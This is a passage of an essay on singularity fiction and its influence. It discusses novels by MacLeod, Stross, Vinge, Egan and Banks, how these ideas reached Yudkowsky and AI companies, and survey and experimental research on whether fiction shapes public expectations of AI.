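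This suggests that Ellen and her colleague disagree about whether cooperation with the Jovians can last. Cooperation can last if each side expects to meet the other again and can punish a betrayal. A mind that improves quickly may soon be able to wipe out its partner in one blow, so that there is no later meeting. Ellen's comets could do the same to the Jovians, who therefore have as much reason to fear her as she has to fear them. Under her philosophy, the true knowledge, neither side has a reason to hold back except the fear of failing. Shalizi adds that the true knowledge could justify obeying whoever is strong enough to dominate, and by that reasoning a human race that lost the war should serve the Jovians.

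Ellen's comet attack succeeds, and readers disagree about whether she was right to launch it. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, could not tell whether she was humanity's saviour, the worst mass murderer in history, or both. Allbery found the politics unbelievable, because most people want a government they can ignore. But he thought MacLeod gave good reasons on both sides, and he knew of no other novel in which unmodified humans fight a hard takeoff to a standstill. In *Accelerando*, by contrast, the survivors have no chance of fighting and can only move away.

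The attack is much harder to defend if the Jovians are conscious. In the newsgroup discussion *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (Sullivan, 2005), Damien Sullivan pointed out that they are, and that Ellen was wrong to think of them as zombie programs. Her side could have justified a defensive war without settling whether the Jovians were conscious, but not killing everyone on Jupiter, including any who meant no harm.

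Egan came to think he had overlooked a similar wrong in *Permutation City*, where Durham's customers let intelligent life evolve from microbes inside their private universe. He now regrets this more than anything else in the book, because billions of creatures able to suffer would have to struggle and die along the way. He thinks anyone who did it would be "utterly morally bankrupt", and that the first AI to emerge from such a process would be entitled to despise its makers. He returned to the subject in "Crystal Nights" (2008), in which a billionaire breeds artificial minds this way and the first researcher he tries to hire refuses on moral grounds.

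### The charge that the singularity is a religion

In MacLeod's novel, Ellen calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Stross said in the Doctorow and colleagues discussion that MacLeod had picked up the phrase elsewhere. Sceptics have used it ever since, but the novel is a strange place to take it from because, as Sullivan noted, MacLeod's nerds turn out to be right. They do upload themselves and wake up afterwards.

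In a 2007 column for the science-fiction magazine Locus, Doctorow called the singularity a "progressive apocalypse", in which so much progress happens that none is left. He described Vinge's singularity as the moment when people upload their minds. Vinge had never required uploading, so Doctorow had already added a promise of heaven to the idea. In a talk reported in The Space Review's *The rapture of the wonks*, Stross complained that later writers had "contaminated" Vinge's idea in this way. He said that for some people it had become a secular religion in which AI arrives, turns people into AIs and takes them up to heaven.

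Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest academic case in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular science books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, and found much the same structure. In both, people feel trapped in a corrupt world and in bodies that decay. They expect a perfect world to replace this one soon, and expect to enter it in new and better bodies. Both treat this outcome as inevitable, although in Kurzweil's version evolution brings it about instead of God.

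Stephens also cites research tracing many of these ideas directly to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and fossil expert who expected human minds to converge on an Omega Point that he identified with God. But Stephens finds that the singularity mirrors classical Marxism too, which has its own final utopia. If a Christian heaven, a communist revolution and a computing forecast all fit the same structure, people may simply like to imagine history that way.

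Novelists have another reason to end with something like a religious experience. The SF Encyclopedia's *Transcendence* entry quotes Alfred Bester as saying that he had built his novel *Tiger! Tiger!* (1956) to such a climax that he saw no way to finish it except by going mystic. A writer who has promised minds beyond understanding faces the same difficulty, so an ending full of light and wonder may be weak evidence of what the writer believes.

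In *The Rapture of the Nerds*, Doctorow and Stross mock both the believers and the people who stay behind. Huw, a potter, disapproves of the cloud, although his own parents have gone up to it. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the United States has shrunk to a backwater called the Sovereign Christian States of America. Its Christians remain on Earth after the programmers have ascended to the cloud. The cloud's inhabitants look at America for reassurance when they doubt their decision to leave Earth.

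Doctorow and Stross were kinder about the idea than their book's title suggests. In the online discussion, Doctorow described the book's attitude as ambivalence rather than contempt. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and said he would find it "kind of cool" if everybody uploaded tomorrow.

The standard reply to the charge is that a prediction can resemble a religious story and still be true. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit Earth also describes fire from the sky and the end of the world, but we can check the prediction by measuring the asteroid's orbit. Whether machines can design better machines likewise depends on computers, algorithms and the difficulty of the next improvement, and Geraci's comparison has no bearing on these.

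If a hope is so appealing that people would hold it whether or not it was justified, the number who hold it is poor evidence that it is true. A participant in the Doctorow and colleagues discussion quoted a test for this kind of wishful thinking from Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, who remarked that people who predict utopia always expect it before they die. The evidence for this is mixed. Vinge, who was 48 in 1993, gave dates he could have hoped to see, though he died in 2024. According to Stephens, the American historian Henry Adams predicted his own version of the great change for 2025, more than a century after he was likely to die. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea in 2012 on a collection of published AI predictions and found little sign of this pattern.

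The charge also fits some versions of the singularity better than others. Kurzweil expects to live forever and hopes to recreate his dead father, much as religious believers hope for eternal life and reunion with the dead. In his 1993 essay, Vinge promises no salvation and treats human extinction as a real possibility. The forecast of an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on a resemblance to heaven, since an explosion that killed everyone would still fulfill it.

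### Whose futures these are

In the same discussion, Stross was asked to list the unspoken beliefs of traditional science fiction. He named faith in progress through science, a colonial attitude to empty territory, and a preference for the mind over the pleasures of the flesh, and he thought they were still at the core of the genre. All three appear in stories about uploading. Characters leave their bodies behind and turn planets into computers, and writers seldom consider whether anyone else might have wanted those planets.

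The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles criticized the preference for mind over body in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She argued that people who dream of uploading assume that information can leave its body unchanged, and that they inherit an older picture of the human being as a free individual who owns himself. That picture only ever fitted the few with enough wealth, power and leisure to live that way. Egan's *Permutation City* supports her argument to some extent, since most of its Copies are of dying billionaires, but Egan had noticed this himself and made unequal access to immortality part of the plot.

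Sullivan noticed that many of the writers who took up these themes were Scottish or lived in Scotland, and that several were socialists. He guessed that a Marxist habit of treating people as material things had prepared them for uploads and engineered bodies. The guess is hard to test, but a group of friends and rivals wrote much of the best-known fiction on the subject, so assumptions about the future that look common may be those of a few people. Geraci likewise treats the hope of escaping into machines as a Western vision that Moravec and Kurzweil helped to spread, and notes that other approaches to robots are common in Japan.

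The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem used some of the same ideas quite differently in *Golem XIV* (1981). The American military builds a supercomputer, Golem, to plan its wars, but it loses interest in strategy and lectures to scientists instead. Golem says that intelligence rises by crossing a series of barriers, and that a mind which crosses one can no longer make itself understood to those below. People could follow only by giving up what makes them human. Golem neither offers to upload them nor goes to war with them, and one day it stops speaking. Lem had worked out much of Vinge's idea of an event horizon before Vinge's first article on the singularity.

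In *Harmony* (2008), by the Japanese writer Project Itoh, governments put microscopic machines into every adult after a nuclear catastrophe to monitor their health, and treat each body as a public resource. Officials also develop a way to bring all of a person's desires into agreement, but discover that this removes consciousness, which exists only to settle conflicts between desires. When a wave of suicides and killings threatens to bring society down, they switch the system on for almost everyone. People go on working and looking after one another in perfect health, but they are no longer conscious.

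## How the novels reached AI researchers and technology companies

Many people who work in technology say that science fiction influenced them. The evidence for such influence comes in three strengths:

- Testimony: somebody says that a book influenced them.
- Borrowing: a term or plan visibly comes from a particular book.
- Difference: events would have gone another way if the author had never written the book.

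It is easy to find people who say science fiction shaped their lives, but their testimony does not show that they would have lived differently without it. After Vinge died in March 2024, one reader commented under File 770's obituary that his 1987 story collection, *True Names and Other Dangers*, had set the course of their life, but added that they might have ended up in the same place eventually. Suppose a hundred AI researchers credit a novel with their choice of career, and seventy of them would have chosen it anyway. The novel changed thirty careers, but all hundred researchers would tell an interviewer the same story, and none could be sure whether they were among the thirty.

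The novels' intended readers were also likely to work in computing whatever they read. In the online discussion with Doctorow and colleagues, Stross said that he, Doctorow, Vinge and Neal Stephenson wrote mainly for people who knew computers and cared more about things getting smarter than about things going faster. It is easier to believe that the novels influenced one person's small decision. The host of Singularity Weblog, for example, says Stross's work was part of the reason he started the site and its podcast.

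### Novelists and technologists in the same conversation

Vinge's novella "True Names" (1981) is about hackers who meet in a shared virtual world and hide their real identities. Kelly (2010) reported in *Singular Visionary* that many veterans of the internet called it a seminal influence on their ideas about privacy and anonymity. MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* adds that the word "cyberspace" came from Gibson's *Neuromancer*, and that the "Metaverse" of Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) helped lead to online worlds such as Second Life. The words were certainly borrowed from fiction, but it is less clear that the technology was, because students at the University of Essex had built a shared text world, MUD, in 1978, before any of these stories came out.

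Vinge also knew AI researchers in person. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a talk at a 2010 conference on applications of AI and another at Singularity University in 2012. Another commenter on the obituary remembered bringing him to speak at Google at about that time. A Carnegie Mellon robotics site hosts a copy of his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), and Kurzweil's site reprinted it as *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993). Researchers who took the idea from Vinge may therefore have got it from his lectures and essays without reading the novels.

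The Extropians mailing list brought novelists and technologists together more regularly. In 2025 Stross told the news agency AFP that the list's members were "interesting and very odd people" who were keen on self-improving AI, the singularity, space colonies and freezing the dead, and who leaned strongly libertarian. He first met Ken MacLeod through the list. Hal Finney, who took part in the list's debates, reviewed *Rainbows End* for the movement's online magazine, according to More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*.

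Stross also made fun of the list. The revolutionaries in *Singularity Sky* believe in "Marxism-Gilderism", named after Karl Marx and the American technology writer George Gilder. On Lebkowsky's forum in 2003, a member who called himself R. U. Sirius said he had enjoyed the parody of the extropians but imagined few readers would get it. Stross replied that far more people knew about the extropians than belonged to the group. He called himself a "fellow-traveller" who shared their goals but found some of their methods dubious.

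Ideas also passed from forecasters to novelists. Stross told the same forum that he had stolen the clock in *Accelerando*, which measures progress by the solar system's computing power per kilogram, from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which he called "The age of emotional machines". Kurzweil's best-known chart measured computing power per thousand dollars. Stross kept the exponential scale but replaced dollars with kilograms. He expected his own fiction to miss something enormous, and gave Bruce Sterling's mid-1980s novel *Schismatrix* as an example. He thought it still read like new work, except that it never uses the word "nanotechnology". When the novel came out, Eric Drexler had not yet published the book that made the idea famous.

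Stross told AFP he believes Kurzweil "strip-mined" the Extropians list for his predictions. This is weaker evidence than a first-hand account, because Stross is describing someone else's influences. Kurzweil had also published a book of forecasts, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, in 1990, the year before the list began.

*Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, collects the novel's passages about computing power and reads them as a scenario for real AI. Stross replied in the comments that the book was much less optimistic than that, and that even the family who seem to survive are simulations run by Aineko, the AI that poses as a cat, for its own reasons. He also said that present AI was a bubble and that he was pretty certain it would burst within months, which had not happened by October 2026. Another reader asked him to restate the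 prediction as a probability about Nvidia's share price.

A forecaster who finds Kurzweil's curve in a novel may take it for a second opinion, although Stross was only repeating the first one.

### One sentence on page 47

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-documented case of a reader influenced by Vinge. At eighteen he described that influence to the Extropians mailing list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He had grown up wanting to upload himself and walk through his favourite fictional worlds. Then, on page 47 of a library copy of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*, he read that greater intelligence would bring history to "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Before long he had published his own essay on the subject, though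 he soon considered large parts of it wrong.

Yudkowsky's account is unusually good evidence because he wrote it down early, cited the page, and went on to do what he had said he would. But the sentence that changed his plans comes from an argument in Vinge's commentary on his stories, not from the stories themselves.

Yudkowsky's early work borrows often and openly from science fiction. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) he offered guesses about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity", and he called superhuman minds Powers, as Vinge does in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In *Singularity Fun Theory* he asked whether immortals would have to alter their own minds to avoid boredom, and gave the contented carver of table legs in Egan's *Permutation City* as his example. In a later essay he borrowed Vinge's word "godshatter", which in the novel means the fragments of a dying Power's mind that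 a man carries in his head. Yudkowsky used it for human desires, which he described as the scattered remains of evolution's single aim, reproduction. His argument comes from evolutionary biology and doesn't depend on Vinge's image. On LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, a commenter on *Vernor Vinge who coined the term technological singularity* called Vinge a major influence on the forum's whole culture.

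In 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. He thought people should build them anyway. In 2000 he and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013), originally to bring the singularity about. Within a few years he had decided that a superhuman mind would not be good unless its designers solved some very hard problems, and he has warned ever since against building one. Yudkowsky seems to have chosen his work because of Vinge's sentence, though he drew opposite conclusions from it at different times.

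### From a library book to two companies

The institute helped run the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference. Around the 2010 meeting, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding the AI company DeepMind, met the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, had helped DeepMind find money when few people would consider the subject, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

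One could therefore trace two of the world's leading AI companies back to page 47. But Vinge's sentence made the difference only if four conditions hold: Yudkowsky would not have come across the idea elsewhere, nobody else would have held such a conference, Thiel would not have met the founders in some other way, and no other investor would have replaced him. If each condition had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be one in sixteen.

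The first link looks especially replaceable, because the idea was also available outside fiction. Good published the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Legg has credited Kurzweil's nonfiction book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with shaping his early expectations. Vinge himself told *Strange Horizons* that people who think about technical progress run into the singularity "for the most part independently".

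### Executives and their favourite fiction

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks published the first of his Culture novels in 1987. The Culture is a rich, peaceful civilization without money, and superintelligent machines called Minds run most of it. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Altman as men who have said they like Banks.

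Musk's borrowings are the easiest to see. His company SpaceX lands rockets on barges named after Banks's starships, and he has used Banks's term "neural lace" for the kind of brain implant his company Neuralink works on. The barge names don't affect how the rockets work. Scientists had been trying to connect brains to computers since the 1970s, so Neuralink's technology had sources besides Banks, although the novels may have made Musk more willing to fund it.

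In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used Banks's novel *The Player of Games* (1988) to suggest that decent values can win even in a contest designed for the ruthless. In the novel, a man from the Culture visits a brutal empire that chooses its ruler through a very complicated game, and beats the emperor at it. The story is weak evidence for Amodei's claim, since Banks chose the outcome. Earlier in the essay, Amodei warned that talk of uploads and space travel makes people take predictions about AI less seriously.

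Altman's favourite example has been Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with a talking operating system. At the end of the film, the operating systems outgrow human company and leave. In May 2024, on the day that OpenAI demonstrated a new voice assistant, Altman posted the single word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced the operating system in the film, said soon afterwards that she had turned down his request to voice OpenAI's assistant. OpenAI said that the voice belonged to another actress and that it had not meant to imitate Johansson, but it withdrew the voice. The company would surely have made a talking assistant without the film, since Apple's Siri dates from 2011, but the film probably affected whom it asked to voice the assistant.

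### Telephones for Afghanistan

In October 2010, David Betz, who taught war studies at King's College London, suggested giving every Afghan a free mobile phone to weaken the Taliban. He wanted ideas to circulate where neither side could control them. His model was *Singularity Sky*, in which telephones fall on a backward colony and its government collapses within days.

Betz named the novel and explained the parallel, so the borrowing is clear. There is no sign that the proposal made any difference. Betz presented it as a crazy idea, and millions of Afghans were already buying phones. The telephones in the novel bring down a government because the Festival answers them and hands out machines that can make anything, including weapons. A phone that reaches only other Afghans offers much less, which weakens the parallel. Stross had also said that the gifts caused atrocities and left most of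 the colonists thinking as they had before, so a planner who followed the book closely might have hesitated.

### Forecasts in the form of stories

Some forecasters have begun to write fiction themselves. Yudkowsky explained why in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (Horgan): "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience". Diagrams can explain the proof of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but he has to write a character who reasons that way to let readers feel what it is like.

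*AI 2027*, the scenario about the fictional company OpenBrain, is the most widely read forecast of this kind. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors wrote it one period at a time, asking at each point what would most plausibly come next. After finishing the first draft, they threw it away and started again. They also ran exercises in which people played governments and companies. One co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In May 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had read it, though he did not say it had changed any policy.

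Someone writing an essay about the future can say that governments will react, but someone writing a forecast as a story has to decide what the president knows in a particular month and what he does about it. Such detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a plot has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has only about a 35% chance. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave a higher probability, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

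The scenario's dates and numbers at least let readers check it. Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of their other predictions to be roughly on schedule. In the story, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take about 35 months, until March 2028. The grade is informative, but the authors marked their own work, and it covers only the least dramatic part of the plot, when the feedback loop that drives the rest had barely begun.

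Nobody could grade *Accelerando* this way, and Stross never meant it to be graded. He expected the novel to be obsolete by the time he finished it.

In May 2026, Jack Clark published a lecture he had given at Oxford on how to deal with AI's success, along with a short story about how a singularity might go well, in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which is trying to build the kind of machines that singularity fiction describes.

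### Warnings that people read as plans

Stross has come to regret some of this influence. *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (Werdmuller, 2023) quotes a November 2023 talk in which he offered "a heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. The title refers to a joke posted in 2021 by Alex Blechman, a writer and game designer, in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a technology company proudly announces that it has built one. *Did you ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living* (Willison) reproduces another passage, in which Stross says that rich men read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map".

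Stross made the case more briefly in a Scientific American opinion article, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They...* His examples include Musk's plans for Mars, Bezos's plans for giant habitats in orbit, Thiel's funding for AI and life extension, and Zuckerberg's $10 billion spending on a Metaverse. Stross argues that novelists are entertainers who recycle earlier novels, much as a language model might train on the output of other language models, and that old prejudices about race, empire and the superiority of a gifted few therefore pass from book to book and then to billionaire readers.

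The economist Noah Smith replied in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that Stross's two complaints hardly fit together. Stross said that the billionaires mistook warnings for plans, which would mean they misread their books, but also that they absorbed the prejudices of old science fiction, which would mean they understood those books very well. Smith also found few real warnings on Stross's list, because novelists usually present space settlement and longer lives as good things. He doubted that the books had given anyone their politics, since science fiction contains every kind of politics and readers may choose what suits them.

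Banks's popularity gives Smith some support. Banks was a socialist, and if readers adopted the politics of the novels they read, his billionaire admirers should be calling for an end to private wealth. Boucher and McAvan argue instead that the Culture novels themselves excuse authoritarian methods, through a secret service called Special Circumstances that does a utopia's dirty work, so a powerful reader need not misread Banks to like him. They also quote the writer Sam Freedman, who thinks that technology leaders take the cyberpunk dystopias as prophecies of a world they must escape, which would mean they did recognize the warning. OpenAI's founders seem to fit this description better than Stross's, because they said openly that advanced AI might be dangerous and gave that as a reason to build it themselves.

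Another reply is that many of these projects had technical sources. The habitats that Bezos favours come from Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who published his calculations in *Physics Today* in 1974. Smith does not deny that fiction inspires engineers, and it may well affect which projects rich people fund. But it is much harder to find a novel that explained how to build the AI systems of the 2020s. In a letter that Willison (2023) posted, the computer scientist Donald Knuth found it fascinating that, as far as he knew, no novelist had foreseen the stage before the singularity, in which millions of people talk at almost no cost to machines with only a trace of intelligence. Engineers trained those machines to predict the next piece of a text, a task that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had studied in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter.

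## What is known about fiction's effect on public expectations of AI

Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons, has asked whether people would fear lethal robots if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. ICDS (2018), a defence research centre in Estonia, quoted his question and answered that science fiction had influenced the public. Such influence is harder to establish for a whole population than for Yudkowsky because most people, unlike him, cannot name the page that changed their minds.

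### What the claim is and how to test it

The claim is that stories about powerful machines change how likely people think various AI futures are. These expectations may have little to do with how people feel about those futures. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate short statements about the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Across 71 statements, average ratings of risk and benefit accounted for 96.4% of the variation in how positively people judged them. Average ratings of likelihood were not significantly related to how positively people judged the statements. A film could therefore persuade its audience that a machine takeover is likelier without making them like AI any less, and a researcher who measured only how much they liked AI would miss the change.

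Film-goers may also worry more about AI than other people even if films have no effect. Suppose that half of 1,000 people follow technology closely. Of these 500, 60% worry about AI and 80% have seen the Terminator films. Of the other 500, 20% worry and 30% have seen the films. Within each half, viewers and non-viewers are equally likely to worry, because the films have no effect. Yet altogether, 270 of the 550 viewers worry, or 49%, compared with 130 of the 450 non-viewers, or 29%. People who already worry about AI may also seek out films about it, or remember those films better.

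Researchers can avoid these problems by assigning films to viewers at random. One group would watch a film about a dangerous AI, and another would watch an equally exciting film without one. Both groups would then estimate the chance of particular events, such as people losing control of AI. The researchers would need to ask again months later, because the effect might fade. DW reported preliminary evidence that some effects of a film on viewers' empathy last at least three months, but that film was not about AI.

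### What people said in 2019

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports the best-known survey on the subject. It covered 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, 85% of whom had heard of AI. Cave and Dihal had earlier sorted English-language stories about intelligent machines, both fiction and nonfiction, into four hopes and four matching fears. The survey presented each hope and fear as a single statement. People said whether they had heard it in the media or in conversation, and rated from 1 to 10 how excited it made them and how likely it was. The table counts ratings of 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely", and excitement ratings of 1 to 3 as "concerned".

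| What AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
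| Let people live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

These figures show that the ideas were in circulation, but not that people got them from fiction. Cave and colleagues called the fourth statement "Uprising", although it doesn't mention a revolt. Someone who had only read a newspaper report of a scientist's warning would recognize the statement too.

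Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe "Artificial Intelligence" to a friend. Only 14 people mentioned fiction in their written answers, which the researchers considered too few to support a conclusion. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and only two named *The Terminator*. The question's wording may have brought Spielberg's title to mind.

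Fiction may have had more effect on what people thought AI looks like. A quarter of the 622 people who described AI mentioned robots, and Cave and colleagues attributed this partly to films and stories, which often give AI a body. They also noted that tabloid newspapers tend to illustrate even harmless AI news with a picture of the Terminator. In the less well-off social groups, where tabloids sell well, 39% of people had heard the idea of powerful machines, compared with 47% in the better-off groups. One might expect the reverse if readers had learned the idea from those pictures.

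Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Asked where they had learned about AI, 40% named films or television shows. Slightly more named social media (45%) or television reports (42%), and only 13% named products they had used. One American said that anyone who knew science fiction would know that it always ends badly. But Kelley and colleagues did not test whether people who named films had different expectations of AI, and some may have learned from films only that AI exists.

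Survey answers differed widely between countries. Asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, 30% of Americans gave worried answers, compared with 14% of South Koreans and 9% of Indians. Hollywood films are popular in all three countries, so they cannot explain these differences by themselves. The comparison is rough, though, because the Indian sample was young, 70% male and drawn from online panels whose members are known for giving agreeable answers. South Koreans were the most likely to call AI useful, and often mentioned home assistants and other devices they already had.

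Researchers also struggle to find people to compare film-goers with. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several well-known AI films. Those respondents probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

### What one newspaper printed

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined whether coverage of AI is mostly gloomy, as its critics often assume. Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph and mark its mood and any particular hopes or fears.

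Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, yet the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Both can be true because an article counted as expressing a fear if even one reader found it in a single paragraph. An optimistic article about driverless cars would add to both totals if one paragraph expressed a fear of losing control of AI.

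This rule also allowed some mistakes. When Fast and Horvitz checked it on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. The readers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, so the figures for any single year are unreliable. The figures also come from one newspaper, which most of the public does not read, so they are a poor measure of public expectations.

Fast and Horvitz used Skynet and the 2014 film *Ex Machina* as examples to explain "loss of control", so their measurements drew on fiction. They also tracked which subjects the newspaper's keywords linked with AI. The link with science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, well before fears about control increased. If stories drove that increase, their effect was delayed by years.

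### Films and killer robots

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on whether films affect support for banning autonomous weapons, and described it for Good Authority, a politics website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which reminded them of the films before they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

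Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others were, and only the keenest fans were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions, so the reminder probably did cause the extra opposition among these fans. They could not randomize who had seen the films, so the general difference between fans and everybody else could have another cause, as in the example of people who follow technology. The experiment shows that a film somebody already knows can affect an answer when a question brings it to mind, but not that films made people afraid.

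Finding no general effect also doesn't rule out a small one. Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers differ. An experiment with 500 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the sample to above 57% of it. It would often miss a smaller effect. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people in each group.

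Carpenter had argued before the experiment that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, whatever campaigners call them. She did think the name affected press coverage. In the experiment, few people gave science fiction as a reason for their opposition. Participants wrote instead about morality and what could go wrong in battle. This supports her view, although people do not always know where their fears come from.

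### Science fiction can also make people keener

Young and Carpenter's science fiction fans were unusually wary of autonomous weapons. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), which reports an American survey, found that people who watched more science fiction tended to support AI more. The two results need not conflict, since people can be wary of autonomous weapons and still support AI in general. But they suggest that it is too simple to say that science fiction fans are more afraid of AI, let alone that science fiction makes them afraid.

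In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults whether they supported the development of uploading and whether they thought people would ever achieve it. On a five-step scale of support, those who watched science fiction nearly every day scored about 0.9 points higher than those who seldom watched it, after adjustments for age, income and other differences. But they were not significantly more likely to think people would ever achieve uploading. People who followed science news were more supportive of uploading and also more likely to expect it. If science fiction affects these viewers at all, it seems to affect what they want more than what they expect, though perhaps people who already like the idea of uploading watch more science fiction.

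A few experiments have assigned people to watch particular films. In one, some participants watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a leading role, and others watched a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterward of what humanoid robots are, and people with a clearer idea tended to be more open to them. The robot film was a friendly one, and a frightening film might have had the opposite effect.

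In three experiments described by the Alliance for Peacebuilding, the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris gave young people extracts from dystopian fiction such as *The Hunger Games*, and gave other groups different material or none. The dystopian fiction made participants more willing to say that radical and even violent political action can be justified. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, it did not reduce their trust in government or their interest in politics. So fiction can change political attitudes, at least briefly, but even specialists may be wrong about which ones. These stories were about tyranny and had little to do with AI.

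### Whether fiction matters less now that people use AI

These surveys, from 2019 and earlier, describe people who mostly had little direct experience of AI. NatCen (2025), a British research institute, points out that people have dealt with AI directly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That experience might make the films less influential.

Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues tested part of this idea in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*. In April 2023, when many people had still never used a chatbot, they had some of their 220 participants chat briefly with one. The conversation changed how people felt about that kind of system, but not how they felt about AI in general. Fiction could therefore still be shaping people's broader expectations of AI, though three years of daily use might change those expectations in ways that one short conversation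 did not.

Everyday use of AI has not made Americans calmer about it. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Films about dangerous machines had already been popular for decades, so they are unlikely to explain a change that took only four years. News about AI's effect on jobs, fraud and schoolwork probably contributed more.

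A single survey question about "AI" can also hide differences between its uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a large British survey, criticizes earlier research for treating AI as one thing when people judge its uses separately. A person might welcome software that detects cancer and dread an armed drone. If films affect these judgments, the effect should be strongest for the uses they portray, and an average over all uses would mostly hide it.

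*Conditional Values* (2026), a comparison of several countries, found that the most consistent predictor of favourable views of AI was a general belief that science and technology do good. People usually form such beliefs over many years, from school, work and family as well as from stories. Someone who holds them firmly may still view AI favourably after watching a film in which a computer murders its crew.

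The most informative recent experiments on stories use AI as a tool but are not about AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write stories about their own futures. Participants answer questions about their lives, and the system uses the answers to write the opening of a story. It then suggests short continuations while they write the rest. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, those who used the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, with 894 participants, the story was about an attack on satellites that disrupted daily life.

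Some participants instead read a story by an expert on the same general topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much difference the personal story made, in standard deviations.

| Effect of the personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
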